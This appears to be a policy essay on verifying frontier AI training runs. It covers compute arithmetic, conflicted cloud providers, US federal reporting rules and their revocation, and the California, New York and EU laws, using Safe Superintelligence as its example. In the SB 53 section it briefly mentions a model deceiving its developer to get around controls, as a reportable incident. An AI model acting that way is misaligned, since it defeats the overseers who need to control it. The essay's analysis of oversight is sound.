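# Alternatives to conflicted cloud providers for verifying frontier training runs

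## What must be verified, and why the cloud provider is a doubtful witness

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. Thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit the training data. Many AI developers rent these machines from a compute provider, the company that owns and operates them, which is usually a cloud company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The provider is therefore an obvious source for a government that wants to know what a lab has trained, because it already meters the machines for billing.

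The cloud provider often has a stake in what verification finds. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point to the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, and to companies such as Google that build data centres for their own models. A compute provider is conflicted if it has invested in a lab, depends on its spending or competes with it. Such a provider may still hold the best records of a training run outside the lab.

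Verification means checking a declaration, the lab's or cluster owner's own statement of what it ran, against evidence that the declaring party could not easily have falsified. How useful a conflicted provider's records are depends on which part of the declaration is in doubt. The size of the run is the easiest part to start with.

### How to calculate the size of a run

The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips performed:

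operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips deliver. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

Take 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. The server version of the H100 has a rated peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At 34% utilisation the sum is

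40,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 1.05 × 10^26

This is just above 10^26 operations, the threshold in several US rules. The number format matters as much as any other input. The same chip has roughly twice the peak speed in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so someone who used the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit run would report about double its true size. Newer chips leave more room for error. NVIDIA advertises one of its Rubin systems as 5.5 times as fast as its Blackwell systems, but that figure is for a 4-bit format.

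Published estimates can also be wrong here. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. They state neither a peak rate nor a number format, but their figures imply a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third less than the BF16 rating. At the BF16 rating and the same utilisation, their cluster would perform 1.57 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and cross the threshold after about 57.

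A developer can also calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For the standard transformer design, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. An outsider who has both numbers can compare the result with the hardware total, but a lab that publishes nothing doesn't provide them.

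Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a provider to do the hardware calculation. A theoretical estimate, which the provider can make from billing data, multiplies the number of chips a customer has reserved by their peak rate, the time and an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements, such as readings from counters on the chips, memory traffic, traffic between machines, or electrical power. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise linearly with performance and needs calibrating for each device. Even the empirical estimate is only an upper bound on the size of a run, since the provider cannot know that every operation went into the model in question.

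### Four claims, and two ways to be wrong about them

An outsider might want to check that a declared run took place on the stated machines and dates, and to check its size. They might also want to know which data the lab used, whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities, and how it protected the weights. And they might want to know that the lab did not carry out any undeclared runs.

The last claim, that the lab declared everything it should have, is about completeness, while the others are about correctness. An accurate declaration can still be incomplete. Completeness is much harder to check, because the checker has to rule out an undeclared run on any suitable machine anywhere, rather than verify a named cluster, date and number.

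Suppose a lab rents 80,000 H100s for 90 days and declares one run on 40,000 of them. At 34% utilisation, the whole rental could deliver about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, and the declared run accounts for half. The other half might have been idle, or used for small experiments, inference (running finished models to produce outputs), or a second run over the threshold. The provider can see this gap without looking at any code, and can ask the lab about it. Keeping accounts of computing therefore gives partial evidence of whether the lab has declared every run over the threshold.

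But if the lab rented the second 40,000 chips from a different company, the first provider's records would still account for all its own chips, and it could not see the second run. Only pooled records across providers would reveal that run, and only if both providers took part.

Claims about data and safety steps are harder for the cloud provider to check than claims about a run's size. A large run needs a lot of chips and power for a long time, which is hard to hide from the company supplying both. But filtering recipes for nerve agents out of the training data barely changes the power draw.

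### What the provider already records

*Governing Through the Cloud* makes the fullest case for using cloud providers and is the baseline for judging everything else. Heim and colleagues give providers four jobs: securing the machines and models, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Record keeping is the easy job, because it mostly means keeping data that providers already collect. Verification is more demanding, because the provider has to compare the customer's account with its own measurements.

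The table sets out the kinds of information that Heim and colleagues distinguish.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware reserved, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Whole cluster | Power, network traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
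| Individual machine | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The workload itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

The gap in the last row is deliberate, because cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they need to maintain the cluster or the law requires it. No lab would rent on other terms. The provider therefore normally cannot read the code, training data or weights. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently verify such details without direct access to them, though hardware that proves selected facts about a computation while keeping the rest secret might eventually make this possible.

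A provider can often use the remaining rows to work out what kind of job it is hosting. Large training runs in 2024 were recognisable because they used tens of thousands of chips fairly constantly, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside world. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider first identify which of its hardware configurations could support a frontier run, then build a classifier from labelled examples of jobs on those configurations. Customers who want one of these configurations would have to prove their identity and declare what the machines are for. The provider would compare the classifier's result with the declaration and follow up if the two disagree or the result is unclear.

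One classifier, trained on records from an MIT supercomputer, told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about this number. Researchers had generated most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. The patterns also change as training methods do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of practice attempts and learns from the good ones, probably looks a lot like inference much of the time.

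A customer might also try to fool the classifier. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where a criminal splits a large payment into several small ones to avoid triggering the bank's automatic report. The last column of the table covers only dishonest customers, not dishonest providers. A lab can hardly alter the record of how many machines it reserved, but the provider wrote that record and could easily alter it.

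### How a stake could bend a report

Heim and colleagues write that where provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress. They do not go through the mechanisms, which are worth examining because the different stakes do not all create the same incentives.

A cloud provider that owns part of a lab benefits financially from reporting a low compute figure. Its stake loses value when a regulator delays the lab's next model or opens an investigation, and a report that the run crossed a threshold makes both more likely. The provider can lower the figure without inventing anything. In the H100 example, assuming 34% utilisation gives 1.05 × 10^26 operations. Assuming 30%, which is equally reasonable, gives 9.2 × 10^25 and puts the run below the threshold. A provider could also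 count two stages of training as separate runs, or classify an ambiguous job as inference.

A provider that owns no shares in a lab can still have a conflict of interest if it depends on the lab for revenue. A provider that has built data centres to serve one lab must pay for them whether or not the lab stays. If it becomes known for questioning its customers closely, the lab can take its next contract to a provider that asks less, and if a regulator halts a run, the machines may stand idle. The provider is therefore likely to ask too little. The step most at risk in the scheme above is the follow-up on an unclear classification, because the provider has the most discretion there and nobody would notice if it did nothing.

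Rivalry gives a provider conflicting incentives. A provider that builds its own models gains when a competing lab is delayed, so it has a reason to choose the high estimate and refer doubtful cases promptly. But it also has to count its own runs, so it might prefer a lenient method for everyone. A lab will also be especially unwilling to let a competitor inspect its code or data, which leaves the verifier with less evidence.

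A cloud provider can be an AI developer's investor, supplier and competitor at once, and there is no reason to think the resulting pressures cancel out. An outsider reading the provider's figure cannot tell which pressures, if any, affected it.

Incentives are not evidence of misconduct. Heim and colleagues base their warning on what the provider and lab stand to gain, not on a case in which a cloud company falsified its records of a training run. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs in January 2024, but it concerned competition. Most conflicted providers may well report honestly, but a verification scheme has to work even when the people reading their reports have no independent reason to believe them.

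### Would contracts, reputation and the law keep providers honest?

The natural reply is that large cloud companies have too much to lose. They sell to governments, banks and hospitals. To falsify logs, they would need engineers, accountants and lawyers to cooperate, any of whom might talk. In the US, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is also a crime.

This reply seems right about outright forgery. A company the size of Microsoft or Google would be foolish to fake months of billing data for one customer. The two sides also have opposing interests, since the provider does not want to leave hours off the invoice and the customer does not want to pay for hours it never had. An existing invoice is therefore better evidence than a report the provider writes later for a regulator. It is still limited evidence, because when a lab reserves a cluster for a year at a fixed price,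 the invoice records the capacity but not how the lab used it.

These restraints are weaker against subtle distortions. For example, nobody would be jailed for assuming 30% utilisation when estimating a run's compute. Contracts mostly require the provider to protect the customer's secrets, which gives it a reason to tell outsiders less. Concern for its reputation may have the same effect, because the customers who rent the largest clusters value discretion. Legal penalties for a false report depend on a duty to report. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, directed US providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, and left domestic labs to report their own.

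Banks also monitor their customers on the state's behalf and have reasons to keep the profitable ones happy. Governments rely on their reports partly because supervisors inspect the banks. Heim and colleagues want something similar for compute providers: spot checks, possibly licences, a register of advanced chips, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, if necessary through antitrust law. The provider's records are useful but need corroboration, and many of these sensible proposals would bring in somebody else to check the provider.

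### A lab with nothing on the market: Safe Superintelligence

Corroboration is hardest to find when a lab releases nothing, because outsiders have no model to test and no technical paper with numbers to compare. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross to build a safe superintelligence without selling products along the way. By late July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion and had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

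SSI's main known supplier, Google, has all three kinds of conflict. In April 2025 Google's cloud business announced that it would sell SSI access to its TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself. Days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* cited one unnamed source for the investment by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Reuters could not establish the terms, but SiliconANGLE later listed Alphabet among SSI's backers. Two other sources told Reuters that SSI was then doing its research mainly on TPUs. So a regulator asking about SSI's computing in 2025 would have had to ask a company that was paid by SSI, reportedly owned part of it, and was developing its own frontier models.

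The arrangement changed on 27 July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership under which SSI would use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to expand its computing by an order of magnitude. SSI expected to reach that scale within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company disclosed the size of the investment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion and said Nvidia would probably recoup it through SSI's purchases of its processors. If so, Nvidia is in effect financing its own sales, and has a stake in SSI as both shareholder and supplier.

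The public knows neither how many chips SSI had nor how many it will get, so even with the tenfold figure it cannot fill in the first term of the formula. Nvidia presumably knows much more. It says it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. That access makes it unusually well informed, but the investment means it is far from independent. Nvidia's position also matters in schemes where chips sign their own records, because those schemes require trusting the chip maker.

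Nvidia did not say who would house the new systems, which determines who the witness would be. Google could be the host, since its cloud rents out Nvidia chips as well as its own. So could a specialist such as CoreWeave, which according to TechRadar will be among the first clouds to get Vera Rubin and is receiving capital from Nvidia. Nvidia's announcement does not mention CoreWeave, which is only an example of how a host with no shares in SSI could still depend on one of SSI's shareholders. SSI could also run the machines itself.

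In that last case there would be no outside provider. Google and Meta are already in this position when they train in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues count such companies as compute providers, so that they can't escape a reporting rule by calling their usage "internal". That closes a legal loophole, but the company that trained the model still keeps the records.

On 26 August 2026 Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected the company's first language model by early the following week. Sutskever did not comment. A launch would give outsiders one model to examine, but they still would not learn about earlier runs that SSI kept to itself or a stronger successor still in the data centre. The same article carries speculation that SSI's models keep changing their weights while in use. If so, it would be hard to say when a training run had ended,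 and therefore which operations to count.

### Five questions for any design

We can ask the same questions about every verification method as it would apply to SSI. The conflicted provider's answers are the baseline for the alternatives to improve on.

- Who is the witness? For rented machines it is the provider, with whatever stake it has in the lab. For a lab that owns its cluster it is the lab.
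- What starts the duty? A law needs a trigger, such as training above 10^26 operations, using a model inside the company, or releasing it. The provider starts metering as soon as the rental begins, but without a trigger it need not tell anyone what it has measured.
- Would the design catch a false declaration? An honest provider could catch a false date or a badly understated size. It could not catch a false account of the training data or the safety tests.
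- Would it catch an omission? Possibly, on the provider's own machines. A run on someone else's would escape it.
- Does it need a release? It does not. A provider can measure a run that never leads to a product, and for a lab like SSI this is the strongest reason to want its records, conflicted or not.

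## Reports by the developer to government: Executive Order 14110

A government that doubts the cloud provider can question the lab instead. The United States began to do this under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required developers to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a large model, whether or not they released it. President Trump revoked the order after the department had conducted one survey and proposed a rule, but before it had a permanent reporting system. The design is still worth examining in detail because a reporting duty that starts with training would cover a lab like SSI.

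### One report on the model, another on the cluster

Section 4.2(a) of the order, which appears in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two separate duties.

Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or demonstrating an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the weights and the training process from attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Dual-use foundation models are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them.

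Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company therefore had to report its cluster even if it never trained a model. But the order did not require a cluster's owner to name its customers or describe what they ran.

Section 4.2(c) of the order would have required cloud providers to report their customers' large training runs, but only if the customers were foreign. Google would have had to identify a French lab doing such a run on its machines, but the government would have relied on SSI, an American company, to report its own runs.

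### From one survey to quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The Bureau sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. The survey therefore could not reach labs the Bureau did not know about, or labs founded later, such as SSI in June 2024.

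On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed to replace the one-off survey with regular reporting. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the country. It had four steps:

1. Every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company with a training run or cluster above the thresholds would notify the Bureau by email. The notice had to include anything planned for the next six months, so a notice on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
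2. The Bureau would send questions about the model, covering at least the topics in Biden's order. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and another 14 if they were still incomplete. For questions that merely clarified an earlier answer it would have seven days, and could request more.
4. A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

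The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person, which is trivial for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

Six months' notice would let a regulator ask about a run before it began, but the notice depends on what the lab says it has planned. Suppose a lab files its April notice, decides on 20 April to start a run that day, and crosses 10^26 operations on 17 June. The next notice is due on 15 July. If the Bureau sends its questions that day, the answers are due on 14 August, nearly two months after the run crossed the threshold. Labs don't usually decide on such expensive projects overnight, so an honest lab would have listed this run in April. But a lab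 could claim that it decided late, and the Bureau would find that hard to disprove.

### Which runs and clusters counted

Biden's order set interim thresholds, and the Bureau proposed to change several of them.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
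| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Links between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of machines | A single data centre | No condition |

Some of these changes tighten the reporting requirement and others loosen it. Two neighbouring data centres joined by a fast link, each with a peak of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would have been two clusters under the order, both too small to report. Under the proposed rule they would be one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20, and the owner would have to report it. But a large cluster with 200 Gbit/s links met the order's networking condition and would not meet the Bureau's.

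The change from "model" to "training run" could affect whether a lab has to report. Suppose a lab spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and another 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the order's threshold. The Bureau's definition of training covers both stages, but the proposed rule does not tell labs to add them together. The lab could therefore argue that it had carried out two runs, neither of them reportable.

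The Bureau counts multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one. "Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. But the proposed rule does not specify a number format, so 10^20 operations per second could mean about 101,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit rating or about 51,000 at its 8-bit rating.

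There is also a mismatch between the two thresholds. Take a cluster with half the reportable peak speed, running at 40% utilisation:

speed delivered = 0.5 × 10^20 × 0.40 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

time to reach the threshold = 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

So the lab would have to report a run of just over 58 days, while the cluster's owner would have nothing to report. In the earlier example, too, only the lab would have to report. The 40,000 H100s have a peak of about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, two-fifths of the cluster threshold, but their 90-day run comes to 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

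The Bureau could have closed most of this gap by lowering the cluster threshold. A threshold of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, or roughly 16,000 H100s, would cover the cluster used for any 10^26-operation run that takes up to 180 days at 40% utilisation. However, many more owners would have to report, most of whom never host a frontier run.

### What the government could have learned about SSI

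The proposed rule would have required SSI to report as soon as it planned a large enough training run, whether or not it sold a product, released a model or published a paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined "company" broadly enough to include research centres and non-profits. Outsiders don't know whether SSI has ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the notices were meant to reveal this kind of information. A new lab might have had a grace period, because the Bureau's general survey rules let officials exempt an organisation that has been in business for less than a year. SSI would have been eligible for this exemption until June 2025.

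The developer's report would also have covered matters that a cloud provider normally cannot see, such as plans for future runs, safety tests and who holds the weights. However, the developer had to report the results only of red-teaming it had done, and neither the order's reporting duty nor the proposed rule required it to do any. A lab with no customers to reassure might do little red-teaming and so have few results to report.

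The larger problem is that the government relies on the lab to report truthfully. In a typical Bureau survey, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. If the company doesn't answer, the Bureau can issue a subpoena and then go to court, and anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that has raised more than $7 billion, though an executive might take prison seriously. But prosecutors first have to learn that an answer was false. The 14-day correction procedure would not help them, because it deals with incomplete answers, and a complete form with a false number would pass.

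Labs' reports of their plans are even harder to check, because the Bureau's survey page describes any forecasts that companies provide as speculative. That is reasonable for a manufacturer estimating next year's orders, but it makes it difficult to hold a lab to what it said it intended to train.

The report on the cluster could have provided some corroboration. In 2025 SSI was doing its research mainly on Google's TPUs, so Google would have reported any cluster above the threshold. Google's stake in SSI matters less here than in estimating a run's size, because the location and capacity of a huge data centre are difficult to misstate. But the required details did not include the tenant. The Bureau could have asked, since its list of topics was a minimum and, under its survey rules, a confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse a refusal to answer. It would then have been asking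 a conflicted provider about its own customer. If SSI had run its own machines, both reports would have come from SSI.

Even so, officials who knew a cluster's capacity could compare it with the runs its tenants declared. A large gap would be a reason to ask questions, as with the half-declared rental of 80,000 H100s.

The design is weakest at catching omissions. The quarterly confirmations are a good idea because a company hiding a run would have to make a false statement, for which it could be punished. But they applied only to companies that had already filed a notice. A lab that never reported its first large run would not have to file confirmations, and the Bureau could not tell it apart from a lab with nothing to report. A company with products might reveal an unreported run by releasing a new model, but SSI, which has no products, could stay silent for years without anyone noticing.

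The rule covered the foreign branches of US organisations, but a foreign subsidiary is usually a separate legal entity under another country's law. A training run by such a subsidiary on machines outside the United States might also not have had to be reported.

### Objections to the order

The government required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare US industry to supply the national defence. The Bureau argued that a chatbot company's safety tests are relevant to military supply, a link critics can fairly question, because makers of military equipment already use AI. It said the government therefore needs to know which companies can build the most capable models, whether those models are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The Act also defines national defence widely enough to include homeland security and the protection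 of critical infrastructure, and it gives the president broad powers to demand information and inspect records.

This argument is stronger for some questions than for others. Counting the country's large clusters looks like an ordinary industrial survey, but quarterly questions about red-teaming, with no end date, look more like regulation of a civilian industry. SSI sells nothing to anyone, including the armed forces, so securing military supplies is a weak reason to send it questions. The risk of theft is a much stronger reason, because stolen weights are dangerous whether or not their owner has a product.

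A second complaint is about using computing power to measure danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, objected to the thresholds. The general argument against them is that a small model trained on the right data may be more dangerous than a big one, and that developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations as methods improve. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower.

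Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only selects which labs to question, and that the questions then address the dangers directly. The threshold is also practical because a lab can estimate the size of a run before it starts, when there is no model to test. This seems decisive for a lab that releases nothing, since a trigger based on ability would depend on tests that only the lab could perform. But the order would still have missed small, dangerous models, and these arguments do not show that 10^26 was the right number. According to the Bureau, that figure exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models in use in September 2024. The order did direct the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date.

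Under the survey rules, the Bureau treats every answer as confidential, and an official who wilfully leaks one faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer. Companies had reason to want this protection, and the Bureau itself called the information extremely sensitive and invited advice on how to store it. Without confidentiality, a lab as private as SSI would probably tell the government as little as the law allowed. But confidentiality also means that the people best placed to spot a false report, including former employees, suppliers and rival researchers, never see it.

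The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested a partial remedy. The first recommendation in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* was a voluntary channel through which individual staff and third parties could report to the Bureau. Officials could compare these reports with the lab's answers without making the answers public. The channel would be especially useful for a lab that releases nothing, because its employees may be the only people outside its management who know what it has trained. But it would need employees who are willing to take the risk of reporting.

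### Revocation, and what became of the rule and the survey

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other Biden-era measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed another order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy of American dominance in AI.

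The Bureau had not finalised its proposed rule by then, so quarterly reporting was not in force. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the Bureau's survey regulations, but on 20 July 2026 those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of its trade regulations.

The older sections, which contain the general survey rules, remained in place. The Bureau had sent out its January 2024 survey without any new regulation, so a future administration might be able to do the same. That would depend on the Defense Production Act, parts of which lapse unless Congress renews them, and on the president wanting the answers. Trump was able to end the reporting duty by executive order because Biden had created it that way. Ending it would have been much harder had Congress written it into a statute.

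Very little is public about what companies told the government in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the proposed rule, mentions a "pilot survey" earlier that year but gives no results. The proposed rule gives the date of the survey and the type of company that received it, but no names or numbers. Its estimate of between zero and 15 companies is oddly wide, given that the Bureau had sent a compulsory questionnaire to the leading developers less than eight months before. The Bureau may have been protecting confidential answers, or the answers may have left it unsure. Outsiders cannot tell which, and they cannot check whether any company's answers were true.

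Trump addressed the subject again in 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it is intended to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models and does not establish formal licensing.

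## Which reporting laws reach a model that is never released

Trump ended the federal duty to report large training runs when he revoked Biden's order. Laws on frontier models are now in force in California and the European Union, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Yet SSI could probably train a model with more than 10^26 operations, keep it in-house and never have to tell an official, mainly because of what triggers the duties in each law.

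A training trigger applies once a company trains, or starts to train, a model above a certain size. An internal-use trigger applies once the company itself uses the model, for example to write code for the model's successor. A release trigger applies once someone outside the company gets access. One law can attach different duties to each trigger.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Training | Internal use | Release |
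|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Incident reports, but no notice of the run | Risk summaries, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Public report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Registration, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Risk summaries, with the same revenue test | Public report |
| EU AI Act | Model duties in force | Nothing from training alone | Disputed | Notification above 10^25 operations |
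| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | Code, data and weights on request | The same | Forbidden unless the developer complies |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary | Nothing | Nothing | Early access for the government |

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A lab therefore cannot stay below the threshold by counting these stages as separate runs, which the Commerce Department's proposed rule might have allowed.

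A lab becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, but it does not have to tell the state that the run has started. Its main duty before release is to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the listed incidents involve death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That could happen with a model that nobody outside the lab has used, so SSI might one day have to report such an incident.

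The stronger duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. If SSI failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but the state could not fine it under that provision.

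Suppose SSI starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in February 2027, having sold nothing in 2026. It would be a frontier developer from the first day of the run, but it would not count as a large one at any point in 2027, however much it spent. Interest on its savings would probably not change this. The law does not define gross revenues, but even if they include interest, $7 billion at 4% earns $280 million a year, which is below the threshold. If SSI launched a product and brought in $600 million in revenue before the end of 2027, it would become a large developer in 2028.

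A release would not tell the public much about the run either. A developer below the revenue line has to publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use, but not the number of operations in the training run.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with the confidential summaries. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which doesn't affect a lab with no revenue.

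By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. It must also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The current revenue test doesn't capture SSI's resources, because SSI has ample funding but no sales. The test is also hard for outsiders to verify, because SSI is a private company and does not publish its accounts. The Legislature would have to enact any change the Department recommends.

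### Is a minority investor an affiliate?

SSI's investors could put it over the $500 million revenue threshold. Alphabet and Nvidia each have annual revenue hundreds of times that amount, so SSI would be a large frontier developer if either company were its affiliate. The California Legislature defined an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly, but it did not define control.

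California's Corporations Code generally treats control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A court that borrowed this meaning would not usually find that a minority shareholder has control. Globes put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion, which would buy less than 16% of a company valued at $32 billion. The size of Alphabet's stake is unknown. An investor can also gain control through board seats, special voting rights or a veto over budgets, and neither investor has published its terms. If Nvidia were SSI's main chip supplier, it would have plenty of influence over the company, but probably not legal control.

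So SSI is probably not a large frontier developer, though an outsider cannot be certain. Because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, it would be covered even if it never released another model, while an independent lab with the same chips and the same unreleased model would not be. If an investor with a conflict of interest controlled that lab, the lab would come under the stricter rules.

### New York's registration duty

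New York's RAISE Act comes closest to requiring notice before training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027 and adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds.

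Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state. A developer covered by this rule must therefore file before it trains a model, whether or not it plans to release it. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

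The statement lists the company's name, addresses, contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. The list of owners would help an official judge whether a lab's cloud provider has a stake in the lab. The Act does not require the company to list its models, its clusters or the size of its runs. The new oversight office could ask for more, since the Act lets it set the contents of the form and consider further reporting rules. It could not use those powers to waive the revenue test, because the Act itself sets that test.

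That test would exempt SSI for the same reason as in California. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SSI announced offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv when it launched, so it might fall outside the Act even if it had revenue, unless it used staff or machines in the state. A company that failed to register when required would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fine the attorney general wins in court.

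New York opened its AI safety registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July and which starts in 2027. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on California's and New York's laws.

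### Does internal use count in the EU?

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The 40,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass that in under nine days. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

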